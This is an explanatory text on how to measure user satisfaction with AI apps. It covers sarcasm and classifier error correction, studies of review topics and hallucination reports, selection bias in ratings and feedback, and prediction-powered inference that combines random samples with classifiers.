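Reviews often mix criticism with positive points. Obaidi and colleagues found this mix in 32% of a sample of app reviews, compared with at most 5% of texts from any of the four developer platforms they studied. Extracting each opinion separately handles most of these reviews but doesn't help with sarcasm, because software that takes a sarcastic remark literally still extracts it as praise.

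The evidence of sarcasm is often outside the text. "Wow, it remembered my name" could be sincere from a new user and sarcastic from someone who has paid for the memory feature for a year. People who label reviews need to see what a normal reader sees, such as the star rating and the date, or they will make the same mistakes as the software.

In app stores, star ratings offer a simple way to check the model's labels. The analyst has the model label the text without seeing the stars, then has people read the reviews that got a favourable label but only one or two stars. Some will turn out to be mixed opinions, or come from users who thought one star was the best rating, but many of the sarcastic reviews should be among them. Showing the model the stars would probably improve its labels, but the text score would then partly copy the stars, and agreement between the two would no longer confirm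 anything. Messages to a chatbot have no stars, and software can also make the opposite mistake there by reading a pasted error message as the user's anger.

The closest these evaluations come to measuring how often classifiers misread sarcasm is Alfayez and Binkhonain's analysis of 68 texts that all the models misread. They attributed three of these errors (4.4%) to figurative language, a category that includes humour and irony as well as sarcasm. This is weak evidence that the problem is small, because only three of the 68 texts were app reviews and the analysis excluded texts that only some of the models misread. Their example of figurative language, "So initializing high is better than too low", also isn't obviously sarcastic.

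Another test had no sarcasm in it because Obaidi's team had removed the sarcastic entries from one of their GitHub datasets. None of these evaluations reports how accurately a tool labels sarcastic reviews, or what share of reviews is sarcastic. An analyst who needs either number has to measure it on their own labelled sample.

Even a low rate of sarcasm can matter. Suppose 30% of reviewers are unhappy, and sarcastic complaints make up 3% of all reviews. If the software takes all of these complaints for praise, it counts a tenth of the unhappy reviewers as happy. Such errors raise the product's score overall, because people disguise complaints as praise far more often than the reverse. Sarcasm probably also varies with the audience, so a product whose users like to joke would score too well compared with one whose users write plainly.

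### Correcting the count

If an analyst knows how often the classifier is wrong, they can correct the share of unhappy reviewers with a formula that epidemiologists also use, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It needs four quantities:

- p is the true share of reviewers who are unhappy.
- q is the share that the classifier labels unhappy.
- se, the sensitivity, is the share of unhappy reviewers that it labels correctly. This is the same as recall.
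- sp, the specificity, is the share of all other reviewers that it correctly labels as not unhappy.

The classifier's count consists of the unhappy reviewers it finds and the others it flags by mistake:

q = se × p + (1 − sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

Suppose 30% of product A's reviewers are unhappy, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. It correctly flags 27% of all reviewers as unhappy and wrongly flags another 3.5% (5% of the other 70%). The reported total, 30.5%, is nearly right, again because the errors almost cancel.

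Product B is worse, with 40% of its reviewers unhappy, but they often use sarcasm, which lowers the classifier's sensitivity to 0.70. It correctly labels 28% of all B's reviewers as unhappy and wrongly labels another 3%, for a total of 31%. The two products therefore look equally good, although the share of unhappy reviewers is a third higher for B than for A.

Whether the correction reveals the difference depends on where the error rates come from:

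| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| True share unhappy | 30% | 40% |
| Classifier's count | 30.5% | 31% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 30% | 30.6% |
| Corrected with rates pooled over both products | 34.7% | 35.3% |
| Corrected with each product's own rates | 30% | 40% |

An analyst who tested the classifier only on A's reviews would leave the estimate for B at 30.6%. Pooling equal numbers of reviews from both products gives a sensitivity of 0.79, which is wrong for both. Using it makes A look worse than it is and B look better, and leaves their estimates less than a percentage point apart. Getting the correct 40% for B requires error rates measured on B's own reviews. A published accuracy figure from another dataset can't replace them, even if it is correct for that dataset.

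The human labels must include reviews that the classifier marked as favourable, because the complaints it missed are among them. Checking only the reviews it flagged would measure its precision but not its sensitivity. The simplest way to measure both is to have people label a random sample of B's reviews.

With 250 such reviews, about 100 of them unhappy, the corrected figure for B has a margin of error of roughly six points either way. The analyst would do about as well by ignoring the classifier and reporting that 40% of the 250 were unhappy. Combining the classifier with the labelled sample in a different way reduces the margin to about four points. In this example, 90% of the reviews that the classifier labels unhappy really are, and so are 17% of the rest. Weighting these rates by the sizes of the two groups, 31% and 69%, again gives 40%.

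The formula is more useful when the share of unhappy reviewers differs between the labelled reviews and the full set, for example because the analyst deliberately collected extra complaints. It also lets the analyst reuse the error rates on later reviews without labelling a new sample every month. This works only while the rates stay the same, and a new model, a rewritten prompt or a change in the users can alter them.

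A weak classifier limits how much any correction can help. The formula divides by se + sp − 1, which is 0.65 for product B. It was about 0.08 for NLTK on the Stack Overflow sentences, so an error of one percentage point in the tool's count would become an error of about 13 points in the corrected figure. If se + sp is exactly 1, the classifier flags happy and unhappy reviewers equally often, so its count contains no information about p.

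With three labels (positive, neutral and negative), the analyst using the same method needs the rate at which the classifier confuses each label with each of the others, and solves a set of equations instead of one. Every version corrects the score only to what the human labellers would have given, so if they also mistook a sarcastic complaint for praise, the corrected score still counts it as praise.

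## Whether reviews of AI apps are about the AI's answers

A correctly labelled complaint can still be about something other than the AI. Reviews of AI apps mix opinions about four things:

- The model is the trained system that produces the text or images. A company can offer the same model in several products.
- The answers are what the user gets. They depend on the model, but also on the user's question and on anything the app's developer adds, such as instructions, web search or content filters.
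- The app is the software around the model, including its voice mode, its servers and its crashes.
- The terms of sale are what users have to pay, hand over or put up with to get answers. They include the price, message limits, advertising and sign-in requirements such as a phone number.

A star rating combines all four. Suppose two apps use the same model and give equally good answers, and 100 people review each app. Everyone would give four stars for the answers alone, but one app shows advertisements, and 30 of its reviewers give it one star because of them. That app averages 3.1 stars, and the other averages 4.0.

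The product may still deserve the lower rating, because quality in use covers the whole system and a tenant who can't sign in doesn't get a letter. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the answers are worse, or to replace the model to raise the rating.

### How many reviews mention the AI

Chhetri, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *What Users Value and Critique*, collected reviews of 292 Google Play apps that advertise an AI feature, from chatbots to document scanners. They used a language model to find reviews that mention an AI feature, and it identified 894,000, or about 41% of the 2.2 million left after cleaning. Most reviews in this dataset therefore don't mention anything specific about the AI.

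The model sometimes assumed from an app's name that it had AI features, so the team added a list of each app's real features to the prompt. With this list, the model's F1 score was 0.94. The score would probably be lower on the full dataset, because the test included only the 270 reviews on which two people agreed.

AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps*, compared the ratings of reviews on different topics. They used language models to discard uninformative reviews and assign one topic to each of the remaining 1,035,342, which covered 171 apps. In a manual check, 91% of the assigned topics were correct. Reviews about AI functions averaged 4.2 stars, compared with 2.8 for reviews about anything else.

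| Topic | Share of reviews | Average stars |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance | 15% | 4.2 |
| Quality of the generated content | 11% | 3.7 |
| Content policy and censorship | 2% | 2.4 |
| Price and other ways of charging | 14% | 2.2 |
| Technical faults | 12% | 2.1 |

AlMulla and colleagues conclude that low ratings often come from charges and technical problems rather than dissatisfaction with the AI. This is plausible, but part of the gap in ratings between these topics and the AI topics comes from the choice of topics. Hardly anyone writes a favourable review about technical faults, while "creative potential", one of the AI topics, attracts praise. Each review also has only one topic, so a user who liked the answers but gave one star because of the price may count only under price.

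Even the AI performance topic covers more than answers. In a sample the researchers read themselves, 19% of these reviews commented on accuracy and 18% on speed, which also depends on the servers. About 18% reported limitations, such as poor memory, wrong answers or slow responses. Ratings also differed between stores. For apps available in both, reviews about AI performance averaged 4.2 stars on Google Play and 3.3 in Apple's App Store.

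A shift in review topics can change an app's rating even if opinions of the AI stay the same. In this study, the share of reviews about AI functions fell from about 77% in 2019 to 41% by the end of the period. If reviews about the AI had always averaged 4.2 stars and all others 2.8, this shift alone would have lowered the overall average from 3.9 to 3.4.

### Six AI apps compared

Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026), in *What Users Think of Generative AI*, compared reviews of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Claude, DeepSeek and Perplexity. In May 2026 they collected up to 8,000 reviews of each app from Google Play, and added App Store reviews for ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. They removed duplicates, non-English reviews and reviews with fewer than ten words, which left 17,012 of the original 54,748.

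They labelled sentiment with a version of the transformer model RoBERTa trained on tweets. To find topics, they used BERTopic, which represents each review as a point, with similar meanings close together, and finds dense groups of points. The researchers merged these groups into 24 topics, then read each topic's typical words and reviews to name it. About 27% of the reviews didn't fit any topic.

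The most negative topics were about the app and the terms of sale. Of the reviews about advertising, 91% were negative, compared with 89% for sign-in and accounts, 83% for server errors, and 73% for subscriptions and pricing. A high percentage doesn't mean that people raised the topic often. Only 65 reviews were about advertising, while 566 were about sign-in.

Hossain and colleagues combine the two in a "Trust Friction Score". For each of six topics, they multiply the topic's share of an app's reviews by the share of those reviews that are negative, then add up the results. The six are the four above plus message limits and a topic they call "language and trust". The score is simply the percentage of an app's reviews that are negative and belong to one of these topics. Subtracting it from the total negative share leaves the negative reviews about everything else:

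| App | Reviews | Negative | Friction score | Other negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 5,037 | 47.7% | 14.0% | 33.7% |
| Perplexity | 3,594 | 42.3% | 7.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemini | 812 | 38.7% | 5.7% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek | 3,042 | 31.8% | 6.5% | 25.3% |
| ChatGPT | 1,841 | 30.9% | 2.8% | 28.1% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 2,686 | 25.3% | 3.3% | 22.0% |

Claude has the highest friction score mainly because of sign-in complaints, which contribute 8.3 of its 14.0 points. The researchers link these complaints to Claude's requirement that users verify a phone number. Without the sign-in topic, Claude's score would be 5.8, and Perplexity's score of 6.4 would be the highest.

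But sign-in doesn't explain all of Claude's negative reviews. Claude had 1.10 negative reviews for every positive one and ChatGPT had 0.51, so Claude's odds of a negative review were about 2.2 times as high. After the researchers adjusted for topic, store, month and review length, the ratio was still 1.56 (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 1.79). Perplexity's adjusted ratio was 1.60.

The adjustment is too coarse to show that the remaining difference comes from the answers. It used broad groups of topics and put message limits in the same group as voice and image features. Some of the reviews without a topic may also be complaints about the terms of sale. The six friction topics contain only about a fifth of all negative reviews, and the study doesn't show how many of the others are about answers.

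#### How reliable the labels are

Two people labelled the sentiment of 300 sampled reviews, and 279 received a label from both. RoBERTa agreed with the final human labels on 75.3% of them. It was right about 95% of the time when it labelled a review positive and 90% when it labelled one negative, but only about 39% when it labelled one neutral. The sample included many neutral reviews by design. With the full dataset's mix of labels, the same rates would give about 88% accuracy, so sentiment labelling is probably not the study's main weakness.

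The topics are much less reliable. Cohen's kappa was only 0.241 between BERTopic and the human labels, compared with 0.544 between the two people. BERTopic did well on subjects with their own vocabulary, such as account problems, where it matched 75% of the human labels, but it matched none for trust and privacy. People express distrust in many ways, and BERTopic put their reviews into broader topics such as general praise.

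The study therefore can't show how many users distrust an app. The "language and trust" topic also combines complaints about DeepSeek's answers (that it replied in Chinese to questions in English) with distrust of its provider, a Chinese company.

#### How the sample affects the comparison

The ten-word minimum removed 34,530 of 52,080 English reviews, or 66%. BERTopic needs some text to work with, but most of the short reviews were praise. The removed reviews averaged 4.41 stars, compared with 3.54 for those that remained. The filter raised the share of one-star reviews from 15% to 26%.

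Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the filtering inflates the negative percentages, but argue that comparisons between apps remain valid because the same filter was applied to every app. This is doubtful, because by their own figures the filter removed about 88% of Gemini's reviews, 80% of ChatGPT's, 65% of Copilot's and only 48% of Claude's.

After the filter, 26.6% of Gemini's reviews had one star, compared with 16.6% of Copilot's. Among the short reviews of all six apps together, 9.7% had one star. If that share was the same for each app, adding the short reviews back would bring both Gemini and Copilot to about 12%. Gemini's apparent disadvantage could therefore come entirely from how many of its users write short reviews. On the same assumption, Claude would still have the highest share of one-star reviews, at about 21%.

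The reviews also come from different periods. All the ChatGPT and Gemini reviews in the final dataset date from May 2026, while DeepSeek's go back to September 2025. Claude's start in March and surge that month and in April, when the company released major features and changed its limits for free users. Comparing Claude with ChatGPT using these reviews therefore partly means comparing a period of changes with a single later month.

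An app's share of negative reviews also depends on which store the reviews come from. Copilot has the lowest negative share in the table, but all its reviews are from Google Play. On Google Play alone, 22.9% of ChatGPT's reviews were negative, compared with 25.3% of Copilot's. ChatGPT's overall share is higher because nearly two thirds of its reviews are from the App Store, where 35.3% were negative.

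The researchers drew 1,000 random samples with 812 reviews per app to check whether unequal numbers of reviews had distorted the results. Claude had the highest share of negative reviews in 99.2% of the samples. This rules out sample size as the explanation, but not the choice of filter, dates or stores, which were the same in every sample.

The paper also describes Claude's users as especially polarised, with many very high and very low ratings, but its own table of polarisation measures contradicts this. On the bimodality coefficient, which is higher when ratings form two separate peaks, Claude has the lowest value of the six apps (0.814) and ChatGPT the highest (0.896). On the Esteban-Ray index, which measures how far ratings cluster into large, distant groups, Claude ranks fourth or fifth, depending on the setting, and Perplexity or ChatGPT ranks first.

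### Scoring the answers separately

An analyst who uses a language model to extract each opinion in a review can also have it label whether the opinion is about the answers, the app or the terms of sale. As with sentiment, people need to check a random sample of these labels for mistakes.

Short, unspecific reviews need their own category, because "Love it" could refer to anything. Suppose 300 of 1,000 reviews give an opinion about the answers, and 210 of these (70%) are favourable. Another 300 are unspecific, and 270 of these are favourable. The remaining 400 mention only other subjects.

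The unspecific reviews make that figure uncertain. If all 270 favourable ones were about the answers and none of the 30 unfavourable ones were, the share would be 480 out of 570, or 84%. If only the 30 unfavourable ones were, it would be 210 out of 330, or 64%. An analyst can report this range instead of discarding the unspecific reviews or assuming that all of them are about the AI.

### Errors that users don't notice

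Even a separate score for the answers covers only what users noticed. In *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025) searched 3 million reviews of 90 apps for reports of hallucinations, meaning false or nonsensical output that an AI presents as correct. They used keywords to narrow the reviews to about 20,000 and ranked these by how likely they were to report a hallucination. They then read 1,000 and confirmed 350 reports.

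Of these reports, 38% were about factual errors, 25% about nonsensical or irrelevant output, and 15% about invented information. Many of the errors were easy to spot, such as a travel guide calling Paris the capital of England, or an image of a dog with five legs. A made-up court case in a well-written legal letter is much harder to recognise, because the reader has to look it up.

Massenon and colleagues estimate that 1.75% of the 20,000 reviews report hallucinations. They confirmed 350 reports among the 1,000 reviews they read, then divided by all 20,000. If the 19,000 unread reviews contained reports at the same rate as those 1,000, the figure would be 35%. The true share is probably between 1.75% and 35%, since the ranking was meant to put the likeliest reports first.

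The confirmed reports averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for other reviews that mentioned AI features. Part of this gap comes from the selection method, which ranked reviews higher if they had low stars and negative wording. The study also reports a precision of 0.65 for its selection, which doesn't match 350 confirmed reports among 1,000 reviews.

Better data wouldn't turn the number of reports into an error rate, because it also depends on how many errors users notice and how many of those they report. Suppose two chatbots each give 10,000 answers, and 2% of noticed errors lead to a review:

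| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that users notice | 50% | 20% |
| Errors noticed | 500 | 300 |
| Reviews reporting an error | 10 | 6 |

Chatbot B makes 50% more errors but receives 40% fewer reports. This could happen if its wrong answers are more convincing, or if people use it for subjects they know less about.

Conversations give some idea of how many errors users don't mention. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used an AI model to label 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found failures in 63% of them. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The failure was clearly visible in 12%, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

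Some users notice a bad answer and leave without giving any sign of a problem. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so never responded to the answer. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. The labels are also uncertain, because AI models produced them and the researchers measured agreement only between two such models.

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The newer models failed much less often, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so this test can't show whether people now notice a larger or smaller share of errors.

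Reviews rarely contain enough information for an evaluator to find errors that users missed. AlMulla and colleagues report that users complain about wrong output without including their prompt or the AI's answer. In a sample of 96 replies to reviews, developers asked for more information in 29 and said they had fixed the problem in only two. To find the missed errors, an evaluator needs the original conversations and an independent way to check the answers.

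## Who leaves feedback, and how a random sample can correct for it

Even a perfectly labelled set of reviews contains only the opinions of people who wrote one. Premise 3 holds that these people resemble everyone else, or that an analyst can correct for the difference. Reviewers can come to differ from other people in three ways:

- Adoption: people who expect to like a product are more likely to start using it.
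- Staying: people who dislike it are more likely to stop.
- Speaking up: only some of the people who use it ever rate it.

Suppose 1,000 people install a chatbot app that serves 600 of them well. A month later, 540 of those 600 still use it, along with 160 of the other 400. The app now serves 77% of its current users well, compared with 60% of everyone who installed it. If only 80 of the other 400 had stayed, the figure for current users would be 87%. Satisfaction among current users can therefore rise just because unhappy people leave sooner.

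Which of these differences matter depends on whom the score is meant to describe. The app hasn't served people who never installed it, well or badly, so how they differ from users matters mainly when an evaluator applies the ratings to new people, such as when a school considers giving the chatbot to every pupil. People who left did use the app, so a score without them omits some of its worst results.

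### J-shaped ratings

*Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?* (Hu, Pavlou and Zhang, 2007) analyzes about 4.25 million ratings of books, DVDs and videos on Amazon in 2005. The average was about four stars. Five stars was by far the most common rating, and one star formed a smaller second peak, with few ratings in between, so the graph looks roughly like a J. For 90% of products with at least 20 reviews, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the ratings had a single peak.

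The pattern extends beyond Amazon. *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2018) examined more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. Many were extreme and most were positive, according to Columbia Business School's *why online reviews are mainly positive and often do not reflect*.

A J shape could mean that people really love or hate most products. To test this, Hu and colleagues gave 66 students the same music CD and asked them to rate it on a website that resembled Amazon's. The 60 who did gave it an average of 3.12 stars, compared with 3.54 on Amazon. Only about 10% of them gave it one star or five, compared with more than 60% of raters on Amazon.

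Unlike Amazon's reviewers, the students had chosen neither to buy the CD nor to review it, so the test can't show how much of the 0.42-star gap comes from each difference. It also covered only one CD. The students' other answers do support the idea that the choice to review affects the average rating. The more strongly they felt about the CD, the more willing they said they would be to review it on Amazon (a correlation of 0.62), though saying so is easier than writing a review.

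Speaking up can produce a J even when most opinions are moderate. In this invented example, users with extreme opinions are much more likely to write a review:

| Opinion | Users | Share who write a review | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| 2 stars | 200 | 4% | 8 |
| 3 stars | 400 | 2% | 8 |
| 4 stars | 250 | 4% | 10 |
| 5 stars | 100 | 20% | 20 |

The average opinion is 3.15 stars, but the average review is 3.39. The error arises because high and low opinions are not equally common. If as many users held one-star opinions as five-star ones, and as many two-star as four-star, both averages would be exactly 3.

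An average rating is biased if people with higher opinions are more or less likely to respond than people with lower ones. Hu and colleagues go too far when they treat the J shape itself as proof of this bias, because the average can be right even if the shape of the ratings is badly wrong. The average can also be wrong when the shape looks normal.

### Early buyers

Adoption affects ratings most visibly when a product is new. In *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, Li and Hitt (2007) used 135,485 Amazon reviews to track the ratings of 2,203 hardback books from publication. The average rating fell over time for 71% of the books, rose for 18%, and showed no significant trend for the other 11%.

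They fitted a curve to each book's running average, meaning the average of all its reviews so far. Across all the books, the running average after t weeks was roughly

3.89 + 0.42 × e^(−0.156t)

The typical book therefore started at about 4.3 stars and lost half its early advantage in four and a half weeks. New reviewers' ratings must have dropped faster, because the running average still included the high early ratings.

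Li and Hitt think ratings fall because an author's fans buy a new book first. Consistent with this, ratings were more likely to fall if the author had published more books before. Publishers and friends could also have written the first reviews, but leaving out the first five hardly changed the results.

For 427 books, the average rating fell below its long-term level before recovering. The dip lasted from about the sixth week to the nineteenth and was about 0.16 stars deep. Li and Hitt attribute it to disappointed buyers who had chosen the books because of their inflated early ratings.

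Early users of an AI app probably differ from later ones too, but their ratings could be biased either up or down. Li and Hitt suggest that the first buyers of a game tend to be enthusiasts who tolerate bugs, while early adopters of some commercial software may be especially sensitive to them. Subtracting a fixed amount from an AI app's early ratings would therefore be a guess.

### Who rates AI systems

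Researchers with access to AI companies' feedback data treat it with caution. *Working with AI* (2025) used two sets of about 100,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from the first nine months of 2024. The first was a random sample of all conversations, and the second was a random sample of those in which the user gave a thumbs up or thumbs down at least once. The paper relied mostly on the first set because of "the potential for strong selection bias" in the second. It used the second set only to study which activities users rated as more or less successful.

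*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from Claude users, warns that people may rate mainly the interactions that were notably helpful or notably problematic. This would match the pattern in the Amazon reviews and distort the range of opinions. Whether it made Claude look better or worse would depend on which extreme was more common among all interactions.

Pairwise votes often come from people whose purpose differs from that of everyday users. People visit Chatbot Arena, a website that shows them answers from two anonymous models, to evaluate the models. Liu and colleagues compared its conversations with those in WildChat, a dataset from a service that gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their chat logs. They found more edge cases and ill-defined tasks in the Arena data, and consider WildChat closer to users' real needs. A model could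 therefore win on Arena with answers to questions that few people ask in everyday use. But WildChat leaves out people who won't share their logs.

Feedback in follow-up messages leaves out fewer people, but it still depends on users writing again. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports that, in the same Arena data, conversations with such feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 for all conversations. Part of this gap exists because a user can't comment on an answer before the second turn. Even so, a score based on these messages mostly reflects people who had longer conversations.

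### How a small difference becomes a large error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error that comes from who responds. Suppose G is a user's opinion, for example 1 for satisfied and 0 for not satisfied, and R is 1 if the user responds and 0 otherwise. Three quantities determine the error:

- f is the share of users who respond.
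- ρ is the correlation between R and G across all users. It is positive if satisfied users are more likely to respond.
- σ is the standard deviation of G, which measures how much opinions vary.

The respondents' average minus the average of all users equals the covariance of R and G divided by f. This covariance is ρ times the standard deviations of R and G, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives

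error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds regardless of why people respond. But it requires the recorded opinions to be the ones people hold, so misreading sarcasm, for example, would add a separate error.

Nam and colleagues found that developers at Google had rated 0.6% of a coding assistant's answers. If half of all users are satisfied, σ is 0.5. At a response rate of 0.6%, a correlation of only 0.01 then produces an error of 0.01 × 12.9 × 0.5, or about 6 percentage points, so the feedback shows about 56% satisfied instead of 50%.

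A correlation of 0.01 is larger than it sounds, because at this response rate it can't exceed 0.078, the value it would have if every respondent were satisfied. A small difference in behaviour is enough to produce a correlation of 0.01, with 0.677% of satisfied users responding compared with 0.523% of the others.

The size of the error doesn't depend on how many users there are:

| Users | Responses | Margin of error if respondents were a random sample | Actual error |
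|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 600 | ±4.0 points | 6.4 points |
| 1 million | 6,000 | ±1.3 points | 6.4 points |
| 100 million | 600,000 | ±0.13 points | 6.4 points |

An analyst who applied the standard formula to 600,000 responses would be almost certain of a result that is 6 points too high. Meng calls this the big data paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong result.

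Meng expresses the loss as the size of the random sample that would have the same typical error. That size is approximately f / (1 − f) divided by ρ², or about 60 people in this example, whether the feedback consists of 600 responses or 600,000.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between responding and planning to vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. If 1% of eligible voters answered a survey with the same correlation, their 2.3 million answers would estimate Trump's support about as accurately as a random sample of about 400 people. This would happen if the response rate among Trump supporters were only 0.1 percentage points lower than among other voters.

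#### Getting more responses

In the formula, a higher f reduces the error if ρ stays the same, but ρ can rise too. Suppose an app shows a rating prompt that makes both groups ten times as likely to respond, so that 6.77% of satisfied users and 5.23% of the others do. The feedback still shows 56% satisfied, because ρ has risen along with f and the two effects cancel. A prompt reduces the error only if it narrows the relative gap between the groups' response rates.

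A data set that covers nearly everyone has little room for error, even if the selection was somewhat biased. But *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) points out that even a small bias is very hard to overcome with a big data set that covers well under 99% of the population. Meng calculates that with a correlation of 0.05 between whether people respond and what they answer, responses from half of all eligible US voters, about 115 million people, would be worth no more than a random sample of 400. Reweighting respondents by group, for example by age or country, doesn't remove differences between respondents and silent users within a group.

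The correlation can't be estimated from the responses alone, because they contain no information about people who didn't respond. Meng could calculate it because the true result was known after the election. A company can estimate its true satisfaction rate by surveying a random sample of its users. If 72% of thumbs are up but only 66% of the sample are satisfied, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.01 at a response rate of 0.6%. The company could use this value to correct next month's thumbs, but the value would be out of date if a price rise made angry users more likely to respond.

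### Combining a random sample with a classifier

A random sample of a few hundred people avoids this bias but has a wide margin of error. A classifier can label every conversation, including those of users who never give feedback, but its labels may be wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. For an average, their method is a version of the "difference estimator", which statisticians already used in surveys:

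estimate = classifier's average over all conversations − (classifier's average in the sample − users' average in the sample)

The part in brackets is the classifier's mean error, which the analyst can measure because the sample contains both the classifier's labels and the users' own answers.

Suppose a classifier calls 78% of 20,000 conversations satisfied. The company picks 400 of them at random, each from a different user, and asks those users whether they were satisfied. Everyone answers:

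| | Classifier: satisfied | Classifier: not satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User: satisfied | 246 | 18 | 264 |
| User: not satisfied | 62 | 74 | 136 |
| Total | 308 | 92 | 400 |

In the sample, the classifier labels 77% of users as satisfied, but only 66% say they were. It overestimates satisfaction by 11 points, so subtracting 11 from its overall figure of 78% gives an estimate of 67%.

The 95% margin of error combines the uncertainty in the classifier's mean error with the uncertainty in its overall average:

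1.96 × √(variance of the errors / 400 + variance of the classifier's labels / 20,000)

An error is the classifier's label minus the user's answer, so it is +1, 0 or −1. The classifier and the users disagree in 20% of cases, so the errors have a variance of 0.20 − 0.11², or 0.188. The labels have a variance of 0.78 × 0.22, or 0.172. These two variances give a margin of 4.3 points.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
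|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 78% | ±0.6 points |
| The 400 users alone | 66% | ±4.6 points |
| Both combined | 67% | ±4.3 points |

The margin of error on the classifier's estimate is small, but it doesn't account for the classifier's mistakes. Asking 400 people removes the bias. Combining their answers with the classifier's labels improves precision about as much as asking another 70 people would, a useful but modest gain from 20,000 labelled conversations. Labelling more conversations would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having asked only 400 people.

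A better classifier would help more. If it disagreed with users in only 5% of cases, with as many errors in one direction as the other, the margin would fall to about 2.3 points. But if the classifier in the example disagreed with users in 30% of cases and were still 11 points too favourable, the margin would rise to 5.3 points, which is larger than it would be without the classifier.

#### Giving a weak classifier less weight

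*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) addresses this problem by multiplying the classifier's contribution by a weight. A weight of 0 gives the sample's average, and a weight of 1 gives the original method's estimate. The best weight is higher when the classifier's labels track the users' answers more closely.

In the example, the weight is 0.59. The classifier's share is one point higher in the full set than in the sample, so the estimate is 66 + 0.59 × 1, or 66.6%, and the margin falls to 3.9 points. The method used earlier to correct for misread complaints gives almost exactly the same answer. It weights the share of satisfied users in each of the classifier's two groups by the size of that group.

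The *PPI++* paper says that its intervals always improve on those from the sample alone, a guarantee that applies to large samples. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that it can fail in small samples, because the analyst has to estimate the weight from the same few people. For the method to improve on the sample alone when data follow a bell curve, the correlation between the classifier's labels and the true ones must exceed 1/√(n − 2), where n is the sample size. This is only a rough guide for yes-or-no answers. With 400 people the threshold is 0.05, far below the correlation of 0.54 in the example. With 20 people it is 0.24, so the problem is more likely to arise when an analyst splits the sample into small groups.

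The correlation also determines how many people to ask. For a margin of error of 3 points, a company would need about 960 answers without a classifier and about 690 with this one. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for these calculations.

#### Conditions for the method

The sample and the full set have to come from the same population. Surveying users in June can't correct a classifier's average for conversations in March if the app or its users changed in between.

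The analyst also can't use the same 400 answers to build the classifier. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) calls this "double-dipping" and shows, with data on house prices, that it makes the intervals too narrow. If the classifier is a language model, choosing whichever of 20 prompts best matches the 400 answers is a milder form of the same mistake, so the analyst should choose the prompt using other conversations.

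A random sample of conversations overrepresents frequent users, who probably like the app more. Someone with 50 conversations is 50 times as likely to be picked as someone with one. To describe its users, the company should pick people at random and then one conversation from each, and it should give every person the same weight in the classifier's average.

Sampling only current users corrects for some users being more likely than others to leave feedback, but it excludes people who have stopped using the app. In the example at the start of this section, it would give 77% and miss the 300 people who left. The company can include them by sampling from everyone who installed the app in a given month and contacting them by email if necessary.

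How the company asks also affects the ratings it gets. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a study in which an AI interviewer questioned people who had just used a chatbot. The study compares the ratings these users gave when asked for a number with ratings that software inferred from their interview answers. The users' own ratings were significantly more lenient, with many perfect fives, while the inferred ratings included a substantial share of ones and twos. The inferred ratings may be too harsh, since an interview that probes for problems tends to find some. Either way, a company that compares two versions of its app should ask about both in the same way.

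### When people in the random sample don't answer

In practice, many people ignore surveys. Suppose the company had to ask 1,000 users to get its 400 answers. The true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 26%, if none of the 600 who didn't answer were satisfied, to 86%, if all of them were. Randomly choosing whom to ask doesn't narrow this range. A narrower estimate requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

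Suppose 60% of the 1,000 users are satisfied, and 44% of the satisfied users answer, compared with 34% of the unsatisfied ones. The company gets 264 answers from satisfied users and 136 from unsatisfied ones, as in the table above, and reports 66% satisfaction. That is 6 points too high, which is more than the margin of error. Satisfied users are about 1.3 times as likely to respond as unsatisfied ones, the same ratio as in the thumbs example, so the survey is about as biased as the thumbs.

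The classifier offers a partial check because it also labels the conversations of people who didn't answer. If it makes the same kinds of errors on them, it will label about 74% of all conversations satisfied, compared with 77% of those with an answer. This gap suggests that satisfied users are over-represented. In the original example, the share labeled satisfied was slightly lower in the sample than overall, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out the problem.

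Prediction-powered inference would use this gap to lower the estimate from 66% to 63%, which removes only about half of the error. Song and colleagues found that when the chance of having a label depended on the outcome, all the methods they tested were biased, including the one that used only the labelled sample.

The earlier formula for correcting a classifier's count would recover the true 60%, because it uses separate error rates for satisfied and unsatisfied users. It works only if, within each group, users who stay silent write to the chatbot much like those who answer. The company can't check this from the answers it has. The correction also raises the margin of error to about 8 points.

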